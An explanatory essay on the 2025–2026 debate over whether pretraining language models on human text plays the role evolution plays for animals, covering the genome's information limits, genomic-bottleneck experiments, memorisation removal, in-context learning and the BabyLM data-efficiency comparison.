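# Pretraining on human text as a stand-in for evolution in building AI

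## The argument over whether text can stand in for evolution

A large language model is a program that reads and writes text. It is a neural network, so its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers start with pretraining, in which they train the network to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of human writing, much of it from the internet. Later stages now include a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which the training procedure adjusts the weights to make rewarded outputs more likely.

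Animals do not go through anything like pretraining, but they do not start from nothing either, because evolution has already shaped their brains. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) proposed that pretraining does for a language model, crudely, what evolution does for an animal, by giving later learning something to build on. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argues that imitating people is the wrong way to start. In his view, approaches that start this way have lost to methods that learn from experience in the history of AI.

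### The terms, with one small example

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. During pretraining, the network processes sentences such as "The train left at 9:40 and arrived 35 minutes later, at 10:15". At every point in the sentence, it gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token the writer used more likely. Pretraining thus lowers the average of −log p(next token | the tokens before it).

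The result is a base model, a language model that has been pretrained but not trained further, which continues whatever text it is given. Given the train question, it may write "10:15" or a second question about a bus, since worksheets often continue that way. Pretraining is a form of imitation learning, in which a model learns to produce the action or word that a person produced in the same situation. Here the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

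In reinforcement learning the network writes its own answer. A checker compares the answer with 10:15 and returns a reward of 1 or 0, and the procedure makes the tokens of a rewarded answer likelier. In the simplest version the change to the weights is proportional to

reward × gradient of log p(the answer the network wrote).

Pretraining's formula is almost the same as that of policy-gradient reinforcement learning, but it uses the human writer's token instead of the network's own answer and doesn't multiply by a reward. This difference matters because a reward of zero makes the whole product zero, so a reinforcement learner that never succeeds never changes.

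Suppose a network chooses among 50,000 tokens and the right answer takes three of them. With random weights, the network will produce that answer about once in 125 trillion tries and learn nothing from the rest. If pretraining has raised the chance to one in ten, a hundred tries yield about ten rewards, and learning can begin. What a learner already has before a given stage of learning, which makes some answers more likely than others, is its prior. The difficulty of learning without a useful prior is called the cold-start problem. Learning from scratch, meaning reinforcement learning from random weights with no human examples, has to overcome this problem somehow.

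Karpathy ran into this problem in OpenAI's early years. In *Andrej Karpathy*, an interview of 17 October 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had worked on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages, as part of a project named Universe. He wanted it to do office work, while most of his colleagues were training agents on games. The agent pressed keys and clicked at random, so it rarely earned a reward and had almost nothing to learn from. He now thinks the attempt came so early that nobody should have been working on it. Developers today do train agents to use computers, but they start from a language model. This is one researcher's recollection of one project, which may have failed for several reasons, though the arithmetic above is consistent with his account.

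The exchange also assumes an idea from *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton's 2019 essay. The essay argues that general methods that use growing computation, above all search and learning, have beaten methods that build in what people know about a problem. Researchers keep building in that knowledge because it helps in the short term, but it holds them back in the long run. Karpathy reports that people at the leading laboratories treat the essay almost as scripture and consider language models, which improve steadily with more computation, a prime example of its idea. Sutton disagreed that language models are such an example.

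### The exchange, September to November 2025

In *Richard Sutton*, an interview of 26 September, Patel suggested to Sutton that pretraining by imitation gives a model reasonable ways to approach problems, so it gets some answers right and can then improve through experience. Sutton disagreed, arguing that a prior is an initial belief about what is true, so there must be a ground truth to check it against. A reinforcement learner has ground truth because the right action is the one that brings reward, and so does anyone who predicts an event and then sees what happens. In his view, a language model in conversation never finds out whether what it said was the right thing to say. It has learned what a person would say, which Sutton does not consider a substitute for knowing what will happen.

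Patel pointed to models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton conceded that mathematics is different because a system can have the goal of finding a proof. This concession narrows his objection considerably. Where answers can be checked, as with the arrival time of the train, a pretrained model's guesses are right or wrong, and it is hard to see why they would not count as a prior in his sense.

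Sutton said that nothing in principle stops anyone from starting with human knowledge and adding scalable methods later, but that in practice "it has always turned out to be bad". He speculated that this happens because researchers become attached to the human-knowledge approach. He also did not accept that children are a precedent for starting with imitation. He said infants wave their hands and move their eyes with no examples to copy, and squirrels learn about the world without school. When Patel brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that people can learn something as intricate as hunting seals only by copying their elders, Sutton agreed but called this a small thing on top of trial and error.

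Karpathy's post followed on 1 October. In it he concedes that language models are not the clean algorithm Sutton wants, one that could be set running in the world and learn from experience alone. People write the text that models pretrain on and curate the examples that come next, and engineers tune the mixture of tasks for reinforcement learning. Karpathy also grants that animals do not learn from examples of correct output. The nearest case he can think of is a parent holding a child's hand to guide the spoon, and he doubts that even this counts.

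Karpathy disagrees with Sutton over whether the clean algorithm exists. People usually offer AlphaZero and animals as proof that it does. AlphaZero mastered Go without human games, but he answers that Go is a simple, closed world, in essence a harder tic-tac-toe. He also denies that animals begin blank, since a newborn zebra runs after its mother within a few dozen minutes. He calls evolution an outer loop, the slow process that shapes a learner, while the inner loop is the animal's own fast learning. Nobody is going to rerun evolution, but developers have a huge number of internet documents, and training a model to predict them sets billions of weights to useful values. "Pretraining is our crappy evolution", he writes, and he presents it as one candidate solution to the cold-start problem.

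Karpathy calls the minds that come out of this process ghosts. A ghost is a statistical distillation of human documents, whereas an animal is a mind shaped by evolution. He thinks further training might make ghosts more like animals, but the two might also stay permanently different, like planes and birds. He believes the bitter lesson is correct and treats it as an ideal to pursue without necessarily reaching it. He also believes that language-model agents still lack ideas that could come from animals. He attaches "double digit percent uncertainty" to both opinions.

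On 4 October, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel first restated Sutton's case in a stronger form. In this version, most of a language model's computation is used to run it after release, when it learns nothing, and the supply of human data cannot grow the way computation does. Patel replies that imitation and reinforcement learning lie on one scale. He treats predicting a token as a very short episode of reinforcement learning, in which the model guesses and is scored on how well it predicted the true token. The comparison is looser than he makes it because, as Sutton had already objected in the interview, the model's prediction does not influence the next token in the text.

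Patel's argument is stronger when he stops arguing over terminology and asks whether a model of people helps a system learn from ground truth afterwards. He thinks it obviously does. Developers have used reinforcement learning to get models to win Olympiad gold and write working applications, and he says they could not have done so without a prior from human data. He cites no experiment showing that the prior was necessary, a claim Sutton would contest. Still, he expects that a method with no human start will one day outperform the best systems that had one. To describe the period before then, he borrows Ilya Sutskever's comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuel, which will run out but was needed to get from water wheels to solar panels. He also notes that developers reverse evolution's order by making an imitator first and then training it with rewards, whereas evolution produced a creature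 that learns from reward and can imitate when that is useful.

Patel returned to the comparison with evolution in the interview of 17 October. He objected that the genome is much too small to specify the brain's connections, so evolution seems to pass on a way of finding knowledge, while pretraining passes on the knowledge itself. Karpathy largely agreed. He said that he approaches the question as someone building useful things, and that pretraining is the version of evolution that is practical with present technology.

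Karpathy then separated two effects of pretraining. It gives the network factual knowledge, and it also produces internal circuits for abilities such as in-context learning, in which a model adapts to its current input without any change to its weights. He would like to remove much of the factual knowledge, which he suspects models rely on too heavily, and keep the rest as a "cognitive core". On this version of the analogy, pretraining resembles evolution to the extent that the circuits it produces make the model a better learner. He also moved further from Sutton's position than he had in the post, saying that people use reinforcement learning mostly for motor skills and hardly at all for solving problems.

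Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left to found Safe Superintelligence, told Patel on 25 November, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that he did not think pretraining had a human analogue. When Patel suggested childhood and evolution, Sutskever agreed there was some similarity to both, but said that a fifteen-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction of the data a model has and knows far less, but more deeply. Evolution may also supply emotions in a way that text might not. Sutskever had read of a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and could still speak well and solve small puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks. He suspects that emotions act as part of a value function, which estimates partway through a task how well it will turn out. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows that something went wrong before the game ends.

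Sutskever then argued that a strong inherited prior cannot fully explain how well people learn. Evolution may well have prepared people to see and move about, but mathematics and programming are too recent for that, and people still learn them reliably. He concludes that people have some better principle of learning. If he is right, giving models a richer starting point by training them on more text would not close the largest gap between them and people. Evolution could also have supplied the better principle, however, so his argument counts more against the importance of inherited knowledge than against the importance of inheritance in general. Sutskever said that he had opinions about what the principle is but that circumstances kept him from discussing them, so nobody outside his company can test the idea. He later clarified, as The Decoder (2025) reported, that scaling up current methods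 will keep bringing improvements but that something important will still be missing.

### Later statements

Karpathy has since put more weight on the difference between animal minds and language models. In *The space of minds* (29 November 2025), he traced it to what evolution and AI training each reward. Animals had to survive in a dangerous world full of other animals, while language models learn to imitate text, then to collect rewards on set tasks, and then to please the users whose reactions companies measure. His December review of the year, reproduced by MarketNews, added that laboratories had spent much of the computation they had meant for pretraining on reinforcement learning, so 2025 brought models of similar size with far longer reinforcement learning runs. In that account, models still start with pretraining, but most of the year's gains came from elsewhere.

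Sutton's tone changed more. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that he and his former student Khurram Javed founded the company in July 2026 to build agents that keep learning while they operate. In a conversation with the investment firm Sequoia, published as *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called language models a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson, because they scaled enormously with computation until the finite internet began to limit them. He said there is "nothing wrong with prior knowledge" and that prior knowledge and learning should work together. Javed had no objection to any amount of pretraining. Both complained that the weights stop changing once people start to use the model. Sutton did not repeat his 2025 argument that a language model cannot have a prior.

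Sutton has not withdrawn his historical criticism. At a press interview on 19 July 2026 (transcribed in Chinese in 金, 2026, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*), he said the past eight years had disappointed him because the industry had concentrated on human data and neglected learning from experience, after AlphaGo and AlphaZero had shown what simulated experience could do. He added that the arrival of agents was reopening that route.

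Evidence could help resolve much of the disagreement among the four. Karpathy's analogy depends on what evolution supplies to a newborn brain and whether text supplies anything of the same kind. Patel's argument depends on when human data helps a learner get started and when a learner does as well or better without it. Sutton's argument requires the stronger finding that starting from human examples limits what a system can eventually achieve, however much experience it gets afterward.

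The argument is also about whether anyone has a workable alternative to pretraining on human text. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) outlines Sutton's proposal, an agent whose every component learns continually and which keeps creating its own abstractions. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, has founded a laboratory that intends to use no pretraining and no imitation, according to Huang and Lin's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by the laboratory's investors. Javed expects that results with the new approach will get worse before they get better, and he thinks this is why the large laboratories, which have products to protect, cannot adopt it.

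## What a newborn animal inherits and what pretraining provides

Karpathy calls pretraining a crude form of evolution, and his argument rests largely on the zebra, which can run soon after birth. A newborn that moved its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learner does, could not do this, so he concludes that DNA must supply good starting settings for the brain. He suspects that much of what people call learning in young animals is maturation, and that the rest is closer to adjusting something that already works. One difficulty with this account is that DNA can hold very little information compared with a brain.

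### How much a genome can hold

DNA is a string of four chemical letters, so each position carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The human genome has about 3 billion positions, or 6 billion bits, which is 750 megabytes. In *AGI is still a decade away*, his October interview with Karpathy, Patel said the genome was three gigabytes, which is the size of the same sequence in a plain text file that uses one byte per letter. His argument still holds, because a human brain has some 100 trillion connections between neurons, called synapses, and the genome has only about one bit for every 17,000 of them.

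The neuroscientist Anthony Zador had already worked out the size of the shortfall. To list a brain's connections, one must name the target of each, and picking one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, therefore multiplied

10¹⁴ connections × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

or about 460 terabytes. He allowed the genome 1 gigabyte and called the gap at least six orders of magnitude, although his own figures give a factor of about 460,000, slightly less than that. The sum leaves out the strength of each connection, and it assumes that the whole genome serves the brain, so the real gap is wider. Zador notes that the human genome is about average for a mammal, which means the zebra presumably has no more room than a person does.

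Very simple animals can inherit a complete list of their neural connections. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and worms of one inbred strain have largely the same wiring. Recording whether each possible pair of neurons is connected takes about 90,000 bits, and *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024) estimates that the worm's genome can hold up to 200 million. The human genome is about thirty times larger than the worm's, but the human brain has about 14 billion times as many synapses.

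A mammal's genome must therefore hold rules for growing a brain, not a list of its connections. Such rules can be short, since "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. Growing nerve fibres also find their targets by chemical markers on other cells, so one rule about two types of cell can specify many connections. Neuroscientists have long suspected that the cortex repeats one basic circuit with small variations, which would let the genome reuse the same instructions. Zador's list of possible rules includes finding the network that plays Go as well as possible. A rule like that leaves the wiring to later learning, so a genome can hold rules for training a brain as well as for growing one.

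Growth rules can still produce quite specific behaviour. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ in length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species dig like their biological parents. Other abilities are partly inherited and partly learned. When young rats first explore outside the nest, a map of the space forms in the brain's hippocampus. Rats inherit the tendency to make maps, but what each map contains depends on where the rat is.

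Zador expects evolution to favour abilities that are nearly complete at birth. If two species reach the same adult performance, the one born with 98 per cent of it will outcompete one that starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up. Evolution favours learning when it leads to better adult performance, for instance because the surroundings change within an animal's lifetime. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the fruit groves are.

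Six years before Karpathy's post, Zador made much the same comparison between training and evolution. He wrote that evolution also extracts regularities from data, where the data are the lives of countless quadrillions of individuals and the reward is the number of their offspring. Training an artificial network has to do the work of both evolution and learning within a lifetime, so he thought "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for it as "supervised learning".

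Zador also saw a difference that Karpathy's slogan leaves out. An animal passes on only what fits through its genome, a limit he calls the genomic bottleneck, whereas a developer who builds on a trained network normally passes on most or all of its weights. He suspects that the bottleneck helps, because the wiring rules that get through are likely to be general. He points out that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than forty times the size of ours, so evolution could have given people a larger one. This is weak evidence, since a longer genome need not contain more instructions.

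### Experiments with an artificial genome

Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested the idea with two neural networks. The larger one, the p-network (p for phenotype), performs a task. The smaller one, the g-network (g for genome), takes the binary labels of any two neurons in the p-network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running the g-network on every pair generates the whole p-network.

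In each round of training, the p-network practises its task briefly, the g-network learns to reproduce the resulting weights, and the g-network then generates a new p-network for the next round. The new copy is only approximate because the g-network is too small to memorise every weight. In the digit-recognition experiment, the researchers repeated this cycle 500 times, then measured how well a newly generated network performed before any practice, as a stand-in for innate ability.

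| Task | Weights in the p-network | Compression | Performance before any practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% correct (98% after full ordinary training, 10% by chance) |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% correct |
| Sorting small photographs into ten categories | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% correct (89% after full ordinary training, 10% by chance) |
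| Playing the video game BeamRider | about 3.3 million | 492-fold | close to the fully trained score |

In the first row, the g-network uses 1,973 numbers to generate 636,010 weights. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, performance fell to chance, which shows that the ability depended on which neurons the g-network had connected. The shuffled networks still learned much faster than usual, so some of the benefit of good starting weights may come simply from their sizes.

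The compressed starting weights did not generally make the networks better learners. On the photographs, a network with generated weights followed the same learning curve as a randomly initialized one, but began further along it. Starting weights made for digits slightly slowed learning on a similar task with pictures of clothing.

Transfer from the photographs to images of house numbers went better. Copying all the weights cut training from about 20 passes through the data to one, and generated starting weights did equally well with 92 times fewer transferred values. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, which picks up simple visual features, the generated version reached 50 per cent accuracy in about 3.2 passes and the direct copy in 4.8. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch. The bottleneck seems to have kept what was general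 in the early layers, but it could not make specialised layers useful for a different task.

The experiment closest to the zebra used a simulated running animal called HalfCheetah. Networks that learned from random weights often collected their reward by tumbling or sliding on their backs. Networks generated after 4.9-fold compression ran normally and, on their first attempt, nearly as well as they ever would. When the researchers raised gravity by half, these networks did poorly at first but adapted much faster than direct copies of the uncompressed networks, which had to unlearn their odd gaits.

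These results support the claim that a short code can carry a specific skill, as the zebra's genome must. But the compression is far milder than the genome's. Performance in BeamRider stayed good up to about 3,500-fold compression, while a human brain requires a factor of several hundred thousand. The procedure also writes what each network has learned back into its genome, which biological evolution cannot do. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the net effect is similar. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes a method closer to biology, in which Stöckl, Lang and Maass (2022) applied an evolutionary search to the probabilities of connection between types of cell. Their networks had some motor control without learning it.

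In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) studied a network that has to grow. One of their tasks is to report whether the last n digits of a binary sequence contain an odd number of ones, for every n up to some limit. Each time the network mastered one length, they added a copy of the same module of 20 to 80 neurons for the next. The wiring inside a module can be copied, but the connections between modules have to be learned. The researchers either trained those connections directly or had a small network generate them.

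With direct training, the number of trained values grew in proportion to the length of the task and the square of the module size, but with the generating network it hardly grew as the task lengthened. The generated connections also withstood random disturbance better when the modules had fewer than 60 neurons. Some generating networks were slow to start learning, depending on their random initial weights. The researchers trained them by gradient descent rather than evolution. The finding matters for the genome arithmetic because it shows that a set of wiring rules can stay nearly the same size as the network grows. However, the task is unusually easy to describe with a few rules because it repeats one operation at every step.

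### Knowledge, or a way of finding it

Contrary to Patel's suggestion, the size of the genome does not show that evolution passes on only a way of finding knowledge. Deer mice inherit a particular way of digging, and the g-networks encoded a particular skill in a small fraction of the space.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar objection in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, writing that evolution supplies a lot of knowledge, or the seeds of it, in remarkably few bits. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes the genome as holding both innate priors and the learning mechanisms that an animal uses throughout its life. Patel's description best fits Sutskever's example of mathematics, which is too recent to have evolved.

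However, a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 gigabytes, nearly 190 times as much as the genome. It has room for the names of company executives and the text of encyclopedia articles, which no animal inherits. Karpathy would strip out this material to leave what he calls a cognitive core.

One of Karpathy's reasons is that language models memorize much more easily than people do. A model can recite a random string of characters after one or two rounds of training on it, which no person could do after one reading. He thinks people's poor memory helps them because it forces them to look for general patterns. Another reason is the poor quality of the training data. A randomly chosen document from a pretraining set is usually rubbish, such as a run of stock-ticker symbols, and he believes models have to be very large mainly to compress all this material.

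Karpathy guesses that in twenty years, a core of about a billion weights, trained on much cleaner data, could hold a productive conversation and look up the facts it lacked. At 16 bits per weight, it would take up 2 gigabytes, less than three times the size of the genome. Patel asked why it should not be even smaller. Karpathy replied that a model needs some basic knowledge to think with, or it would constantly be looking things up.

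Karpathy's example of knowledge getting in the way comes from programming in the autumn of 2025. He had written an unusual routine for coordinating several processors, and the coding models kept trying to replace it with the standard one because they had seen that one so often. Mowshowitz had noticed the same habit, but he predicts that the cognitive core idea will prove wrong because knowledge is hard to separate from intelligence. In his view, someone equally clever who knew far less would in effect be rather dumb. The models in Karpathy's example may have held too much knowledge of ordinary code, or they may have given too little weight to the code in front of them.

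In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) at the company Goodfire tested how separable the two are in OLMo-2, a 7-billion-weight language model with public training data. They measured how sharply the model's prediction error rises when its weights move in a given direction, averaged over a large sample of text. The average is high when many different inputs rely on a direction, because their effects add up, and low when a direction serves one memorised passage, because moving the weights that way hardly affects other passages. The researchers then removed low-average directions from three of the model's layers.

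Before the edit, the model could complete 99.9 per cent of a set of memorised training passages word for word, and afterwards it could complete 3.4 per cent. Its other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Kind of task | Share of the original score left after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
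| Mathematics with arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The results are roughly what Karpathy would hope for. The model could still reason logically and use facts supplied in the input after losing nearly all its ability to recite. Its recall of rare facts declined most, with accuracy at naming the chief executives of companies falling by 78 per cent, but it could still name the largest cities of countries about as well as before.

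The edit that stripped out memory also damaged the model's arithmetic, a skill that a cognitive core would presumably need. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model repeated the original's reasoning exactly, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that models either memorise sums of this size or use narrow, specialised machinery for precise calculation. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Reasoning scores mostly held steady without clearly improving, so the experiment gives little support to Karpathy's further claim that memorised knowledge holds models back.

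Developers can also try to give a model less knowledge in the first place. *HRM-Text* (2026) trained a compact recurrent model, which applies the same layers repeatedly, on only 40 billion distinct tokens, and the model scored well on mathematics benchmarks. The paper suggests keeping the reasoning model small and supplying facts from an external store, which has not yet been built. The training text was already laid out as tasks, which may account for some of the model's success on tests of the same kind.

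A small core would have to look facts up. According to earlier work cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), the number of facts a model can store grows in proportion to its size, and memorising all the facts in the public database Wikidata would take about a trillion weights.

### In-context learning as the inner loop

In Karpathy's post, something like an animal's own learning begins with the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Patel suggested a different mapping in the interview, with pretraining as the outer loop and in-context learning as the inner one. For example, a model given a few words of an invented language and their meanings can often use them correctly in the next sentence. This ability developed during pretraining, much as an animal's ability to learn developed during evolution. On this mapping, later reinforcement learning would also belong to the outer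 loop, since it too changes the weights before the model is used.

The mapping fits the fact that a model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, as a genome does during a life. Karpathy accepted part of the mapping but objected when Patel said that in-context learning is not gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that training uses. He recalled research in which a network received pairs of numbers lying on a line and learned to predict the next value, and researchers found something resembling gradient descent inside it. He thinks a model may run a small version of gradient descent within its layers as it reads. If so, in-context learning could use similar mathematics to training, but it would still be a separate process that training had produced.

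Patel then asked why a model seems so much more intelligent when it learns from its input than when it draws on its training, and he proposed a calculation. Llama 3, in its 70-billion-weight version, trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per weight, its weights hold

70 billion × 16 bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.07 bits per token,

or one bit for every thirteen or fourteen tokens. When the same model reads its input, it stores about 320 kilobytes of working notes for each token, in what developers call the KV cache. That is some 160,000 numbers of 16 bits each. The ratio between the two figures is about 35 million.

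Both sides of this comparison need correcting. Patel counts every bit of every weight as storage, but Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data, where there is nothing to generalise from, and measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight (*How much do language models memorize?*). If that figure holds for a 70-billion-weight model, much larger than those they tested, the weights keep at most about 0.017 bits per token. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives only about 0.8 bits per weight for another family of small models, which would lower the bits per token further.

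The 320-kilobyte figure, however, greatly overstates how much the model takes in, because the model computes its notes from the tokens, and the notes cannot contain more information about the text than the text itself does. A token drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 16 bits, which is about 200 times Patel's 0.07 bits and roughly 900 times the figure from Morris and colleagues. Mowshowitz adds that most training tokens contain little that is new, so a low average does not necessarily mean that much of value was lost.

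Even the smaller ratio supports the distinction Karpathy draws from it. He calls the knowledge in the weights a "hazy recollection" of the training documents and compares the context to working memory. A model gives a roughly correct account of a book from its training data, but does much better with the chapter in its context. Evolution compresses even more than pretraining does. If a quadrillion animals lived and died to shape a genome of 6 billion bits, the genome holds about one bit for every 170,000 lives.

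In-context learning lacks several features of an animal's lifetime learning, most obviously permanence. A rat forming a map of a new place is rather like a model adapting to a new document, but Zador points out that animal learning can change the synapses themselves. A model starts every conversation with the same weights and no memory of the previous conversation, unless someone supplies notes from it. Karpathy mentions text files that agents keep for this purpose, which preserve what the model wrote down but do not make it more skilled.

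A longer context is another way to remember more, but at 320 kilobytes per token, a million tokens would need 320 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model's weights. Karpathy thinks people solve the problem during sleep, when the brain moves some of the day's experience into a longer-lasting form. He would like models to do something similar by reviewing what happened, generating practice material from it, and training a small set of extra weights for each user. He sees the lack of variety in what models generate as the obstacle. ChatGPT tells only about three different jokes, and a model that trains for too long on its own output gets worse. Patel asked whether lasting memory might emerge if reinforcement learning rewarded a model for remembering things across many sessions, but Karpathy doubted it.

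Mowshowitz is less convinced that models need to learn in their weights, since in principle a developer can put everything relevant into the context. He thinks the more important difference is sample efficiency, meaning how much a learner learns from each example.

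## How people learn from far less data than models

The gap in sample efficiency is easiest to measure in language, because researchers can count words. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) write in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that children can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words. Large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many, roughly 100 billion to a trillion, and still do worse than people on many evaluations.

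### A child's words and a model's

At 20,000 words a day, a child would hear 100 million words in a little under 14 years. Llama 3, the model in Patel's storage calculation, trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words at the usual ratio of four tokens to three words. At the same pace, a child would need about 1.5 million years to hear that many.

That ratio, about 110,000 to one, overstates the difference in learning ability. Internet text covers chemistry, law, programming and dozens of human languages, so a model trained on it learns much more than the grammar of one language. A child also learns from experience that word counts leave out, such as seeing the dog while its father says "dog" or getting a response when it asks for milk.

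The comparison is also uneven if pretraining stands in for evolution, because the model's 11 trillion words are then its equivalent of evolution, which the child's 100 million words leave out. It would be fairer to compare the child's 100 million words with the number a pretrained model needs to learn a language that was missing from its training text.

The BabyLM Challenge removes language models' data advantage over people by limiting how much text they can train on. *Call for Papers* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) set out three tracks. Two restricted entrants to datasets that the organisers had released, one of 10 million words and one of 100 million, both designed with children's input in mind. Entrants could change the network's architecture, its training objective or the order of the training texts (curriculum learning). The third track limited only the amount of text, so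 entrants could choose the text themselves and add other kinds of data, such as pictures or sound.

All the models took the same tests of grammar and language understanding. A grammar test typically presents two sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the keys to the cabinet are lost" and "the keys to the cabinet is lost", and checks which one the model assigns a higher probability. The organisers received more than 30 submissions and used them to recommend ways to train with little data. They held another round in 2024, described in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024).

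Every entrant in a track has the same word budget, so differences in scores must come from the method. The contest is less informative about evolution. Zador noted that training an artificial network has to do the work of both evolution and childhood, and here it has only 100 million words to do so. An entry that reached adult competence would be strong evidence that language needs little inherited preparation. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the networks lack a body and a family as well as an evolved brain.

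### Skills too recent to have evolved

In his November interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever gave movement as an example of an ability that evolution may have prepared people for. Robots can become dexterous after a huge amount of practice in simulation, but he thought they were far from being able to learn a new skill in the real world as quickly as a person does.

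He then discussed how a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, an example he credits to the neural-network researcher Yann LeCun. Sutskever thinks this is possible partly because the teenager can already see so well. He remembers being excited about cars at the age of five and is fairly sure he could recognise them well enough to drive, although a five-year-old spends most of his time at home and sees little variety. The teenager has also spent sixteen years watching the road as a passenger, which the ten hours don't include.

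Sutskever argues that mathematics and programming are too recent for people to have evolved to do them, so he credits people with a better way of learning than models have. He at first included language, then said that he meant mathematics and programming above all. That seems wise, since people have been talking for far longer than they have been writing code, and evolution has had time to prepare them for language.

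The driving example is a problem for this argument because cars are recent too. Sutskever explains this new skill by an old ability, vision, and programming might be explained the same way. Programmers use language to read and name things, plan a sequence of steps towards a goal, and work out what the person who wrote the code intended. All of these abilities were useful long before computers. If new skills reuse old abilities, a skill's newness is weak evidence about whether an inherited prior helped someone learn it.

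Vision clearly helps with driving, but this reply explains very little about how people learn algebra, Python or whatever they invent next until someone shows which old ability helps with which part. And if those abilities are general enough to help with everything, they are hard to tell apart from the better learning method that Sutskever has in mind.

If people learn mathematics by reusing old abilities, they should most easily learn the parts that resemble counting, moving through space or talking, and have trouble with parts that resemble nothing their ancestors did. If they instead have a better general way of learning, this resemblance should matter much less.

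People learn advanced mathematics slowly. In the discussion beneath his post *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that would learn as brains do, describes a girl who takes her first number theory class as a teenager and many years later understands the Langlands programme. The programme is a set of deep conjectures that connect number theory with other branches of mathematics. Byrnes calls the process arduous and says that her younger self would not understand her later notes. She will have seen far fewer worked examples than a language model has, but she needed years of study and textbooks that other people had written.

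Sutskever's other example is two students who take up competitive programming, in which contestants race to solve set problems. One practises for 10,000 hours, works through every available problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever said current models resemble the first student because companies collect every competition problem they can find, generate more, and train on them all.

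Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours. Sutskever answered that such people have the "it" factor, and that he had known one as an undergraduate. This describes the puzzle more than it explains it. It also fits his wider argument poorly. Both students are human and got much the same start from evolution, so whatever separates them is something that many people lack, and it cannot be the method that makes people in general learn better than models.

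The comparison is more useful for explaining why models do well on tests and then make odd mistakes. Sutskever described a model that, when asked to fix a bug, introduces a second one, then brings back the first when the user points out the second. He suspects that developers choose their reinforcement learning tasks with published tests in mind, and that models apply little of what they learn there to other work. Patel suggested that pretraining might be another form of the 10,000 hours, which the model gets without additional practice because the practice is already somewhere in the text. On that view, some of what looks like general ability comes from a very large amount of specific practice.

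Sutskever also allowed that human neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which would weaken his own explanation. In that case, some of people's advantage might come from the brain's hardware, and a better learning method on present-day computers would recover only part of it.

### Emotions as a value function

Patel asked how a teenager can improve at driving without external rewards. Sutskever answered that the teenager has a value function. From the first minutes, a learner can tell how badly they are driving and how unsure they feel, and can correct themselves without waiting for feedback from a teacher. He considers this human sense very robust, with a few exceptions around addiction.

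Models usually train without such help. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before it submits a solution, and the training procedure then applies a single grade to all of those steps. A value function could flag an approach as hopeless after a thousand steps, so that training could immediately discourage the choice that led to it.

Patel pointed out that the developers of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model trained heavily by reinforcement learning, had doubted that value functions would work, because a model can take so many routes to an answer. A programmer may also follow a wrong idea for a while and then go back, which makes progress hard to score partway through. Sutskever replied that this doubt showed a lack of faith in deep learning, and that he fully expected developers to use value functions in future if they were not already.

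Sutskever connected this with the man who lost his emotions through brain damage and took hours to choose his socks. He did not name the patient, but the case resembles a well-known one that the neurologist Antonio Damasio described. Sutskever said the man also made very bad financial decisions, and he takes the case as a hint that emotions shape the human value function in some important way that evolution has fixed in advance.

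The anecdote is weak evidence. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether the man had lost all emotion or only much of it, since it is hard to see how someone with none could function at all. It also questions whether the injury damaged only the parts of the brain that deal with emotion. If the injury also damaged parts used for reasoning, his indecision might have had little to do with feeling.

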